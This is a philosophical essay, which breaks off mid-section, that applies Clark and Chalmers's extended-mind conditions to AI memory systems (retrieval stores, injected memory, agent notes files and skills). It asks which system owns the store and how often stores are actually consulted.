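# Do retrieval stores and agent notes count as part of an AI system's cognition? Applying Clark and Chalmers's conditions

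## The notebook conditions and the kinds of AI memory they are applied to

Extended cognition is the view that things outside the brain can be literal parts of a person's thinking. Its best-known defenders, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argued in *The extended mind* (1998) that a notebook can hold some of its owner's beliefs in the same sense that the owner's brain holds the rest. The rival view, embedded cognition, accepts that people rely on notebooks, calculators and one another, often heavily, but counts these as aids to thinking rather than parts of it. Defenders of the two views can agree on everything that happens when a person consults a notebook and still disagree about whether the notebook is part of that person's thinking.

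The same dispute now arises for AI systems built on language models. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies rarely run one on its own. They usually connect it to document databases, search engines, files of facts about its users, and notes that the system wrote during earlier work. Engineers call most of these "memory". In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) compare a database of this kind with the notebook from the 1998 paper, which Clark co-wrote. They do not settle whether a language model has beliefs. They suggest that readers who doubt it can replace "cognitive" with "computational" throughout the argument and ask whether the store is part of the system that does the computing.

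### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

The 1998 paper starts from the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Clark and Chalmers imagine one player who rotates a shape mentally, another who presses a button to rotate it on the screen, and a future player whose neural implant rotates it as fast as the button does. Few people would deny that the implant's work is part of its owner's thinking. Yet the button does the same sort of computation, and the only obvious difference is that it does so outside the skull. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds mentally. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, before they have decided where to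 put it.

Clark and Chalmers draw from this what philosophers now call the parity principle, on which a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. The principle relies on the reader's judgment about inner processes and rules out changing that judgment because of location alone. It does not explain what makes a process cognitive.

Clark and Chalmers use the case of Otto and Inga to argue that beliefs, and not only processes, can extend outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed this before she recalled it. It was a standing belief, one that a person holds even while not thinking about it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, where he writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them.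 He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and goes there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

The natural reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark (2010), in *Memento's revenge*, called this the "Otto 2-step" and reported that it was still the most common reply he met. He answers that Inga's trip can also be described in two steps: she believed that her memory held the address, consulted it, and then formed a belief about the street. Nobody describes Inga that way, because the extra step explains nothing. If Otto uses the notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory, the extra step explains nothing in his case either. This answer depends mostly on whether he does use it that way, and the conditions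 that Clark and Chalmers go on to list in effect try to spell out what that requires.

Clark and Chalmers add a variant, Twin Otto, who matches Otto exactly from the skin inward but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and the notebook entry accounts for the whole difference in behavior. Two copies of one language model with different databases attached differ in the same way, and such copies are common, unlike physically identical people.

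Clark and Chalmers dismiss several other differences between Otto and Inga as shallow. Otto gets his information more slowly, but they argue that Lucy, an imagined person whose brain is poorly connected to its own memory, still has her beliefs as long as she can reach them without a struggle. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't recall much while asleep either, and we don't say that she loses her beliefs then.

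### Four features in 1998, three criteria later

Clark and Chalmers ask whether a Filofax or the whole Internet counts as part of a person's cognition, and decline to give one answer for every case. They describe the features that make Otto's case a clear one. Clark later restated these features in *Memento's Revenge*, a reply to critics.

| Feature in 1998 | Clark's restatement |
|---|---|
| Constancy: when the notebook's information would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it | The resource is reliably available and typically invoked |
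| Direct availability: Otto can get the information without difficulty | The information is easily accessible as and when required |
| Automatic endorsement: on retrieving the information, Otto accepts it at once | The person more or less automatically endorses the information, and does not usually subject it to critical scrutiny |
| Past endorsement: Otto consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is there because he did | No counterpart |

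The most visible change is the empty cell for past endorsement. Clark and Chalmers already doubted this condition in 1998, because a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and in a footnote they considered dropping every requirement about history. Philosophers still dispute whether the restated list is better without past endorsement.

The constancy condition also changed, though less obviously. The 1998 wording describes Otto's behavior, saying that he rarely acts without consulting the notebook. The restated wording combines availability and use, which don't always go together. A database may be online all year while the system attached to it hardly ever opens it. Clark's own explanation still emphasizes use, since he says that Otto will not answer "I don't know" until he has checked the notebook.

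Clark clarifies that automatic endorsement requires Otto to trust an entry about as much as something he clearly remembers. He contrasts this with other people's opinions, which we tend to examine before accepting. Otto doesn't have to treat the notebook as infallible, since ordinary memory also has lapses. Whether the notebook meets the criterion depends on Otto's attitude towards it. If someone began meddling with the notebook and Otto noticed and grew cautious, Clark says, it would stop being part of his cognitive system at that point. Clark adds that Otto might grow suspicious for no good reason, and compares this to a person who comes to think that aliens are inserting thoughts into their head.

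The restated list is sometimes called the "trust and glue" conditions, for instance in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Extended Epistemology*. The nickname makes the list sound more official than it is. Clark himself calls his criteria "rough-and-ready", and in 1998 he and Chalmers wrote that the notion of belief "gradually" ceases to apply as cases lose the features of Otto's. A Filofax is much like Otto's notebook if its owner rarely takes relevant action without checking it, but its contents count less clearly as beliefs if the owner often acts without looking. Between the clear cases there may be no fact of the matter, or the answer may depend on the standards in play in a given conversation, though they insist that the clear cases remain clear. The list therefore supports judgments of degree, with firm verdicts only near the ends, and scoring a database against it as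 pass or fail demands more precision than Clark and Chalmers intended.

Clark says that Otto's notebook and the implant from the Tetris example count, but that a book in his own home library does not. He gives no reason, but the 1998 paper has a similar case, in which Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to credit Otto with a standing belief based on a guidebook he consults once. Other people rarely count, though a long-married couple who depend on each other to an unusual degree might. The 1998 paper also suggests, half playfully, that a waiter at a favorite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about the best dishes.

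Clark's verdict on Google bears most on AI. He says that mobile access to Google fails the condition of automatic endorsement, because people treat search results with the caution they would give a stranger's claims. It meets the conditions of availability and easy access, since a phone with a search engine is nearly always at hand and quick to use. The verdict is about the typical user, though, and the same store can be part of one thinker and only a tool for another. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers allowed that even the Internet might count for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them, though they thought certain files on a person's own computer were more likely to qualify.

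### Where a language model can hold an address

A language model can get the answer to Otto's question, which street the museum is on, from several places. These places differ in who put the information there, what triggers a lookup and how long the information lasts.

One place an AI system stores information is its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns input into a prediction. Training adjusts them over a vast body of text, and then they are fixed. No single weight stands for the museum's address. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe a model's knowledge as spread across billions of parameters, or weights. If the training text paired the museum with its street often enough, the model can produce "53rd Street" without looking anything up. This is the closest the model comes to remembering the address as Inga does.

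The weights can also lack a fact or hold an outdated one. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) distinguishes these cases by testing a model first without the relevant text and then with it. The model answers some questions correctly without the text. If it declines to answer until it has the text, the fact was missing from the weights. If it answers wrongly without the text and correctly with it, that is a sign that the weights hold outdated information, for example because a museum has moved since training. Correcting this kind of error is awkward because developers have to retrain the model or alter its weights directly, and Zhou and colleagues warn that such changes risk side effects on the model's other abilities.

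The context window, by contrast, is all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models. Anthropic compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (a token is roughly three quarters of a word) and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the whole window holds about 2,500 pages. If the user mentioned 53rd Street ten minutes ago, the model can answer from the window, but a new conversation starts without that text. A bigger window does not change this, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, because it adds no storage that lasts from one session to the next. The nearest human parallel is whatever Otto has in mind while his notebook is open,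 whereas his standing beliefs must be stored somewhere that lasts after he closes it.

Retrieval stores provide one. The term covers any collection outside the weights from which a system fetches information, and in the usual design its contents reach the model by a single route: software copies text from the store into the context window, and the network processes it there along with everything else. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts this in a formula. Simplified, it reads

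output ~ f_θ(current input ⊕ text retrieved from the store)

where f_θ is the network with weights θ, the sign ~ means that the network draws its output from a range of probable ones, and ⊕ means combining the two texts, most simply by placing one after the other. A change to the store changes the output while θ stays exactly as it was, which is Twin Otto's situation in symbols.

Smart and colleagues compared a vector database with Otto's notebook. They built a system named Digital Andy to answer questions about Clark's philosophy, and it illustrates how such databases work. They split 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs. A separate program turned each paragraph into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. When a user types a question, the software computes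 an embedding for it and measures its distance to each paragraph's embedding by adding up the squared differences between corresponding numbers. It copies the 20 nearest paragraphs into the context window with the question and an instruction to use them, and the language model then writes its answer.

This procedure is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, trace the name to a system that fetched Wikipedia passages in a similar way. For the museum question, a paragraph that mentions MoMA's address on 53rd Street should be placed near the query even if it doesn't use the word "museum".

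Whether a system finds a stored fact can depend on how the text is divided. Smart and colleagues asked Digital Andy about Clark's cat, Lolo. With the books cut into paragraphs, the system found the passage and answered. With the same books cut into longer sections, it failed to recognize that Clark had a cat, even though the fact was in the database, because the one relevant sentence had too little effect on the average meaning of a long section. Information in a notebook can also be hard to find, but Otto wrote his own and knows roughly where things are.

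Zhou and colleagues borrow an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman to explain why retrieval helps. A shopping list replaces the task of recalling items with the easier task of recognizing them, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, RAG replaces the task of recalling a fact from the model's weights with the task of using a fact supplied in its context. Retrieval would help just as much if the store were only an aid to cognition, as embedded cognition holds. Zhou and colleagues say they take the engineering lesson from Clark and Chalmers without committing to the stronger claim about what cognition is.

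A search index matches words instead of meanings. It records which documents contain which words, like the index at the back of a book, and ranks documents by how well they match the query, usually giving rare words more weight than common ones. For a query about the museum's street, it favors pages that contain "museum" and "street". Many systems combine word matching with embeddings. A web search engine is a much larger index of the same general kind, and it returns pages written by strangers, which led Clark to rule out Google.

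A search of either kind of store can start in two ways. In always-on retrieval, the surrounding software automatically searches the store on every query, as in Digital Andy. In model-initiated search, a lookup happens only when the model calls a search tool, so the model may answer the museum question from its weights without using the store.

Injected memory requires no query. Software keeps a file of facts, usually about the user, and places them in the context window in advance. Zhou and colleagues list the typical contents as preferences, habits, recurring constraints and earlier interactions. If the software recorded from last month's conversations that the user works at the museum on 53rd Street, that fact may already be in the window when the user says hello. The drawback is that the system has to process the text again on every turn. *Route to Remember* (2026) tried training a user's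 facts into the weights instead. The trained-in memory did well on recent material, but it lost facts as they aged and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. In a text store, a search for a missing fact simply returns nothing.

Agent notes are the kind of AI memory that looks most like Otto's notebook. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Some agents write notes to a file and read them back later. Claude Code, a programming agent, keeps a file named MEMORY.md, which Anthropic describes as Claude's "notes to itself from previous sessions". The notes include commands it learned, patterns it noticed, and mistakes to avoid. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, into each conversation. An agent that found the museum's address on Monday could write it down and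 have it in its context window on Tuesday, provided the entry is near the top of the file. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced a general memory tool that lets other developers build agents that keep such files.

These kinds of memory overlap. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) separates stores that keep plain text records from stores that search by embedding, but either can hold an agent's notes or facts about a user. The file format is little help in judging whether a store is part of the system's cognition. It helps more to know who wrote an entry and what causes the system to read it, because these are the ways Otto's notebook differs from a library book.

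### The order of the tests

Applying the notebook conditions to such stores first requires deciding whose memory is in question. Digital Andy offers at least two candidates, the bare language model and the whole assembly of model, app and database, and the assembly can use a store constantly while the model never calls on it. Once a candidate is chosen, the availability condition concerns whether the store is there and whether the candidate actually consults it before acting. Access has to be checked next, because the Lolo case shows that a fact can be in a store and still be out of reach.

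Endorsement comes after access because a system cannot accept or doubt a passage it never retrieved. This condition concerns whether the system takes retrieved text at face value, as Otto does, or weighs it, as Google users do. The next condition, origin, concerns who accepted the information before it went into the store. It is treated separately because the two versions of the list differ on whether it matters.

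Even a store that does well on all of these conditions may be only loosely integrated with the network, so depth of integration is graded separately. The objections come next, the main one being that close connection to a system does not make something part of it. Ratings of particular setups come last because each depends on all the earlier answers.

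## Choosing the system whose memory is being tested

Otto's notebook clearly belongs to Otto, but a database attached to a language model often has no obvious owner. Unless there is a thinker, the database has no mind to extend. Digital Andy is a good first case because Smart and colleagues' verdict on its database depends on which part of the system they treat as the thinker.

### Digital Andy with its database switched off

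Smart and colleagues wrote 20 questions about Clark's work and put each one to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in four conditions. In two of them, software retrieved text from the database, as paragraphs in one and as longer sections in the other. In the remaining two, they switched retrieval off and gave the model either a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant or an instruction to impersonate Andy Clark.

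With only the standard instruction, GPT-3.5 did badly. Asked who Otto was, it described the Germanic origins of the name, and it didn't recognize "wideware", one of Clark's terms. With retrieval, it got both right. Surprisingly, it also got both right when told to impersonate Clark without the database, and on some other questions it came close to the versions with retrieval. Its training data evidently included Clark's work, and a hint was enough for the model to use it.

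This evidence is thin because Smart and colleagues took the first answer to each question from a single run in December 2023 and judged the quality informally themselves. It shows that the model could answer some of the questions either way, but not how often. A current model would probably know more of Clark's work than GPT-3.5 did, so the overlap is probably larger now.

They call this overlap the redundancy problem. Otto needs his notebook because his brain doesn't hold the address, but if the weights already hold what is in the database, the system may not need the database. They reply by imagining an Inga who consults a notebook just as Otto does, although she could have remembered the address, and they see no reason to treat her use of it differently from his. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper might have managed it mentally, and philosophers who count the paper as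 part of the calculation don't change their minds on learning this. They also point out that the overlap arises only because they chose a famous philosopher, and that a database of unpublished papers would have avoided it.

The reply works only if the system uses what it retrieves. If Inga reads the entry but goes by memory anyway, she gets nothing from the notebook. *The Library Theorem* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how indexed storage helps a model reason, likewise describes a model that already knows the answer and ignores the index as a closed system.

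Smart and colleagues offer two signs that Digital Andy used its retrieved passages. First, the prompt told the model not to mention the retrieved information, but it occasionally did anyway. Second, they asked it about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle about why creatures whose brains try to minimize surprise don't simply stay in dark rooms. The model connected the puzzle with predictive processing, the theory of the brain that it challenges, only when it had retrieval. Neither sign is strong, since a model can mention a passage without relying on it, and the second comes from a single question. When the database and the weights agree, the model would give the same answer whichever one it relied on, so only questions on which they differ can show which one it used.

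### Who opens the notebook

Smart and colleagues take what they call the agency problem more seriously. When Otto wants to visit the museum, he opens the notebook himself. In Digital Andy, the app runs the search and passes the results to the language model. Since the whole process begins and ends with the app, they ask why the app and the database should count as parts of the model's extended process, when one could as easily call the model part of the app's.

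They consider an imagined assistant, George, who looks things up for Otto. If George acts on Otto's requests, or watches Otto closely enough to anticipate his needs, they are willing to say that Otto's mind might still extend to what George retrieves. They don't think the app resembles that George, because the app calls on the model and the model never calls on the app. They conclude that Digital Andy doesn't qualify as an extended system. A footnote adds that the authors disagree about how much the agency problem matters and what follows from it, and that the text gives the views of the lead author, Paul Smart. The footnote doesn't name the dissenters, so the paper shouldn't be taken as Clark's own judgment against retrieval.

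The verdict also depends on a change in what "Digital Andy" means. Early in the paper, the name refers to the model together with the retrieved text, but in the discussion of agency it refers to the model alone. If the thinker is instead the model and the app together, the system that answers the questions also triggers the searches, and the agency problem goes away.

Even if the system being tested is the model alone, the argument about who calls whom seems to rule out too much. A language model never starts itself, so some program has to run it every time. If being run by an app disqualified a model from having an extended memory, it would disqualify every model, including the ones that Smart and colleagues go on to recommend.

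Inga is a problem for it too, because much of what people remember comes to mind without their deciding to look for it, and it still counts as their memory. The parity principle rules out excluding the app's search merely because it runs outside the network. A better reason to exclude the search is that Inga's recall responds to what she is thinking about at the time, whereas Digital Andy's search responds only to the user's words and finishes before the model does anything.

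That reason doesn't apply to active RAG, a kind of model-initiated search. The model answers from its weights when it is likely to do well that way, and otherwise it searches. One indicator is the probability the model assigned to the words of its first attempt. Smart and colleagues think this removes both problems, since retrieval then happens only where the weights fall short, and the model can search repeatedly as its answer develops. They note that ChatGPT could already search the web without an explicit instruction. Software still does the fetching, but at the model's request, like the version of George who acts when Otto asks him to.

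### One file and several possible owners

In the earlier example, an agent notes the museum's address on Monday and has the note in its context window on Tuesday. Suppose Tuesday's conversation is new and the agent uses the note to book a taxi to 53rd Street. Whether the file is part of the agent's memory depends on what "the agent" refers to.

The system could be the weights. Since 1998, Chalmers has asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his three reasons for rejecting the weights as the answer. A model in this sense is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies widely from one conversation to another. A further reason is that the same weights serve a great many users at once, and only one of those users has this notes file. The file is therefore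 no more reliably available to the weights than Otto's notebook would be to him if he had it for one minute in a million.

Hardware is also a poor candidate, because the computing for one conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and one processor can handle many conversations in parallel. Chalmers therefore looks for something that isn't tied to particular machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* retells his comparison to an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still a real thing that a shopper can go back to.

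The equivalent for a language model could be a virtual instance, which is one model running through one conversation. It could also be a thread, which continues even if the company switches the conversation to a different model, provided that the new model takes over the transcript. Chalmers favors the thread. Beckmann and Butlin favor the virtual instance because a model stores numerical records of each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens, and a different model cannot use those records. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and researchers found that it already represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line. If another model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it would have to build its own records from the transcript, and it might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin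 conclude that such a conversation contains two successive minds.

On either view, Tuesday's conversation is a new individual. It can easily read the notes file from the start, but it never wrote the entry, so the file fails the past-endorsement condition on the 1998 list. The address is more like a message from a different individual that ran on the same weights. If Beckmann and Butlin are right about what holds a mind together, the link between the two days is even weaker, because a notes file passes on only a few lines of text, while a model that takes over mid-conversation gets the whole transcript.

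The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and denies that anything persists through a conversation. He thinks successive forward passes (single runs of the network, each producing one token) are too weakly connected psychologically to make up one lasting subject. If he's right, nothing in the system lasts long enough to have a habit of consulting a store, so the question about Otto doesn't arise. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored records connect the passes far more richly than the transcript could.

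Engineers tend to draw a wider boundary. In van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, an agent is a language model plus a harness, the code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of the task. This candidate survives from Monday to Tuesday because the harness does. It wrote the address down, kept it and acted on it, much as Otto did. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent named Ada, for which stored text matters even more. Ada runs on Claude Sonnet, which has no memory between sessions. Software inserts a document called the Card, which includes a list of eleven values, into every session and adds memories retrieved from earlier ones. Without this text there would be little left to call Ada, since the designers say that none of the setup depends on a particular model.

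The widest candidate is the whole application, including the file. The file is then part of the system by definition, just as Otto-plus-notebook contains a notebook, so there is nothing left to test. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Sean Trott asks whether every page that a search engine indexes belongs to a model that can search them. He suggests a narrower system made up of the model, its tool calls and at least the pages it opened in a given operation. That is a sensible way to explain one answer, which is his purpose. But it can't give a system standing memory, because each page joins the system only when the model opens it, and Clark and Chalmers claimed that Otto believed the address before he looked.

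Technical facts alone won't settle which system's memory is being tested. Loi (2026) points out in *This Is So Claude!* that one can know exactly which processes produced a reply without knowing which of them, if any, one was talking to. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single answer may be clearly correct.

The notebook conditions can be applied to any system that can act without the store and lasts long enough to use it repeatedly, even without a theory of AI identity. If the system couldn't act without the store, the answer would be trivial. The model plus its harness, excluding the store, meets both requirements and is the fairest default. In simple systems like Digital Andy, the harness does so little that it barely changes what the thinker is, so the stricter verdict for the model alone deserves equal weight.

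### Computation, cognitive process, belief

The claim that a store is part of a system's cognition has a weaker and a stronger version, and people often wrongly treat evidence for the weaker version as evidence for the stronger one.

The weakest version is extended computation, in which the computation that produces the answer runs across the network and the store together. Smart and colleagues quote Clark on differentiable neural computers, networks that can use an external data store to plan routes on the London Underground. They also note that philosophers describe extended mechanisms that involve no thinking, such as those by which bluefin tuna swim and some insects digest food. So a store can be part of an extended computation in a system that has no mind. Smart and colleagues still raise the agency problem here, because they are asking whose computation the database extends. If the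 question is only whether a computation runs across both parts, Digital Andy's computation clearly does.

A stronger claim is that fetching and reading the text is an extended cognitive process, such as remembering. This requires the system's activity to be cognitive in the first place, and philosophers disagree about what makes anything cognitive. It may help to look for cognition in a larger system than the language model alone. The philosopher Cameron Buckner explores treating language models as components of larger architectures, where they could serve some of the functions that inner speech serves for people. *The Library Theorem* goes further, claiming that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model without one, because the files do the same job as a larger context window. But the theorem establishes only that the combination has an exponential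 advantage over either component alone. Defenders of embedded cognition can accept the proof and still call the files an aid to cognition rather than part of it.

The strongest claim is that the store holds standing beliefs, as Clark and Chalmers argued about Otto's notebook. On this view, the agent would believe that the museum is on 53rd Street even on a Monday night when no part of the system is running. The redundancy problem is more serious for this claim than Smart and colleagues allow in their reply. If Inga keeps a notebook but also remembers the address, she already believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. The notebook may well be part of how she recalls the address on a given day, but it gives her no new belief. Similarly, a database of facts that the model already has in its weights could extend the system's remembering without adding to its beliefs.

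The strongest claim also requires a system that has beliefs. Otto's entry explains why he walks to 53rd Street only together with his desire to see the exhibition and his many other beliefs about streets and museums. Smart and colleagues left open whether Digital Andy has any beliefs.

### Beliefs written in a file

One option is to require less than belief. In an abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems people talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A quasi-belief plays the role of a belief in explaining what a system does, and the term leaves open whether it is a real belief. He ties these quasi-agents to memory threads based on conversations. This makes the strong claim easier to state, since one can ask whether a notes file holds quasi-beliefs without first deciding whether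 the system has a mind. The claim is still just as hard to establish for Monday's note, because one thread wrote the note and another read it.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) argues that language agents have real beliefs and desires. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues populated in 2023 with agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent starts with a written backstory and goals. Software records the agent's observations as English sentences in a file called the memory stream. The language model scores these entries for importance and relevance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which is also added to the stream. One agent, whose initial goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into its plans.

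Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that for such an agent, believing something is best understood as having a sentence that states it in the memory stream. They check this against the main theories of belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act as if it were true. Interpretationists hold that it is to behave in a way that makes sense if one believes it. The party planner fits both theories well, because without the goal little would connect its conversations. Representationalists also require an internal representation with the right content and effects. The sentences in the stream have meaning and influence what the agent does, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents meet this requirement too, with English as their language of thought.

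They acknowledge that two theories of belief might disagree. One, from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, makes dispositions to conscious experience part of belief, so agents without consciousness would be borderline believers. The other defines belief by the role psychologists find it plays in humans, and a Smallville agent may be built too differently from us to qualify.

If they are right, "extended" is an odd word for the memory stream. It extends the language model, which they compare to a cerebral cortex, but it is an ordinary internal part of the agent and holds the agent's beliefs. Otto's notebook adds a few beliefs to the many in his brain, whereas the Smallville agent seems to have all its beliefs in the memory stream.

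That contrast is too sharp, because the weights also guide what the agent does. A Smallville agent acts as if parties need guests, whether or not this is in its file, and a dispositionalist should count this as a belief as much as anything that is. So Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account seems to cover only some of what such an agent believes. Including the rest makes the agent more like Otto, with its weights in the role of his brain and its file in the role of his notebook.

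A sentence in the file also has no effect until the software selects it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how a query about investment advice may fail to retrieve the agent's stored safety constraints because the two texts aren't similar. The model therefore may not have all the relevant entries in front of it when it acts. This is a problem for any theory on which a belief must influence action. If an agent's notes say that its user can't afford to lose money, but its search for stock tips never turns up that line, the agent arguably doesn't believe it.

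## Checking that the store is available and actually consulted

The availability condition requires that the store be available and that the system rarely act without consulting it. Software makes the first part fairly easy to meet, so most of the difficulty is in the second. For example, an address in a notes file doesn't help with a taxi booking unless the system reads the file first.

Heersmink and Sutton (2018), in *Cognition and the Web*, also treat Clark and Chalmers's conditions as matters of degree, and a rate suits such a condition better than a pass mark. The consultation rate is the share of occasions on which the system read the store before acting, counting only those when the store held something relevant to what the system was about to do. Otto's rate for addresses is close to 100%. A tourist who carries a guidebook all week and opens it once has a rate near zero, even though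 the book was always available.

### Reading the rate from a log

Agent harnesses usually keep a log, or trace, of each tool call and its result. It is simple to count the reads, but harder to count the times the agent should have read something, because somebody has to judge what was relevant.

Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, make this point about skills, which are files of instructions for a type of task. An agent sees only a skill's name and description until it decides to open the file. To avoid having to judge relevance, they write each task and its skill to match plainly, then repeat the identical trial many times. Before a pairing enters their main experiment, one reference agent has to open the right skill in 60 trials out of 60. An agent that opens the right skill 95% of the time would do so *n* times in a row with probability 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5%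 once *n* reaches 59. By the same arithmetic, a developer who sees an agent check its notes in ten trials out of ten can rule out only true rates below about 74%.

Studies of search agents use different measures. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts an under-search when a model skips a search and gets that step wrong, judged against a stronger model's answer, and an over-search when a model runs a search but would have given the same answer without it. *MetaRAG* (2026) uses a judging model to identify agents that answered before they had enough evidence, and also prompts the agent partway through to assess whether it has enough information yet.

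These measures track accuracy and efficiency well, but they miss cases where an agent answers correctly without using its store. Suppose an agent gives the museum's address from its weights and never reads the same address in its notes. It hasn't under-searched, but the store played no part in the answer. The redundancy problem probably makes such cases common, so the consultation rate is most informative when measured on facts that the weights lack.

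### Three ways a read can start

| | What starts the read | How it can fail to happen | What the system does without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on retrieval | Surrounding software, on every query | The store is offline or disconnected | Answers from the weights and the conversation |
| Injected memory | Surrounding software, usually when a session starts | Someone has turned memory off, or the entry lies beyond a size limit | Carries on as if nobody had recorded the fact |
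| Model-initiated search | The model, by calling a tool | The model doesn't think a search is worthwhile | Answers from the weights, guesses, or works the fact out again |

If the system is the model plus its harness, always-on retrieval has a consultation rate of 100% by design. That rate is not very informative, since the software would run the same search if the user typed "hello". For the model alone, the rate is arguably undefined, because the model receives text and never consults anything. Injected memory is similar. The network processes everything in its context window, so the system reads every loaded entry in a minimal sense, whether or not the entry is relevant to the conversation.

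Model-initiated search avoids the agency problem, but the model may decide not to search. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a shift in the field from retrieval triggered by fixed instructions towards retrieval that agents initiate themselves. By the notebook conditions, this shift gives systems agency but loses some of the constancy, whereas Otto has both.

### What deployed systems load

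Most current products inject some stored text into the context window and leave the model to read other text when it chooses. *Memorix* (2026) sorts the files that coding agents use by how they reach the context window. The harness loads rule files in full before the agent starts work, except those in subfolders, which it loads when the agent accesses something in that folder. For skills, it loads only the names and descriptions. Ordinary files in the workspace enter the window only if the agent opens them.

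Claude Code loads only part of its notes automatically. It loads the top of MEMORY.md into every session, but Anthropic describes that file as an index and tells users that the details are in separate topic files, which Claude opens when it decides it needs them. Suppose that on Monday Claude writes "museum trip: see travel notes" in the index and puts the address in a topic file. On Tuesday the index entry will be in the context window, but the address will be there only if Claude opens the topic file.

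The documentation describes other gaps too. When the index outgrows the loading limit, the software prompts Claude to shorten the file. The notes stay on one machine. Most helper agents that Claude starts for part of a job don't receive the main conversation's notes, so a helper told to book the taxi could lack an address that the main agent has. Users can add a small script that records which instruction files loaded, when and why.

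Anthropic's memory tool for developers relies on the model to check its stored files. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, its servers automatically add the instruction "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE" to the prompt. Claude then requests the directory, and the developer's application returns a list of file names and sizes. Reading an entry takes a second request. Both requests appear in the log, so this setup is one of the easier ones to measure. The instruction should make Claude consult its memory more often, but it can't guarantee a read as loading the file would.

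As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Memories* described a feature of its coding agent, Codex, that users had to switch on. Once a conversation has been idle for a while, the feature summarizes the work in the background and injects the summaries into later sessions. OpenAI tells teams to keep rules that must always apply in a separate instruction file and to treat memories as a helpful extra. This sensible advice amounts to a warning that the store isn't constant enough to depend on.

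Consumer assistants leave less evidence of when they consult their stores. OpenAI states in *Memory in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every response, but looks for past context when this is likely to improve the answer. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the language model or another program makes that judgment. ChatGPT can list the sources it drew on beneath a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of what shaped the answer, so a user can't use it to calculate how often ChatGPT consults the store. Consultation is easier to observe in Anthropic's app. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude carries remembered topics into new chats, while a search through past chats appears on screen as a tool call.

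Users can also turn these memories off, which Otto's companions can't easily do to his notebook. In the Claude app, a user can disable memory for one chat, but only before sending the first message. ChatGPT users make a similar choice when they open a temporary chat, and can't change it afterwards. Memory is therefore available for the whole chat or not at all. If the system being tested is a single conversation, as Chalmers and Beckmann and Butlin would say, availability is steady, and a conversation without memory isn't a case of extended memory. If the system is the model plus its harness across months of use, chats without memory are gaps in availability, like the times when Otto is in the shower without his notebook.

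### How often models look when the choice is theirs

The best measurements come from skills. Skills hold procedures and Otto's notebook holds facts, but deciding to open a skill is the same kind of decision as deciding to open the notebook. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 practical tasks, each with expert-written skills for that type of work, without telling them which skills to use. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness and counted the runs in which the agent opened a skill supplied for the task.

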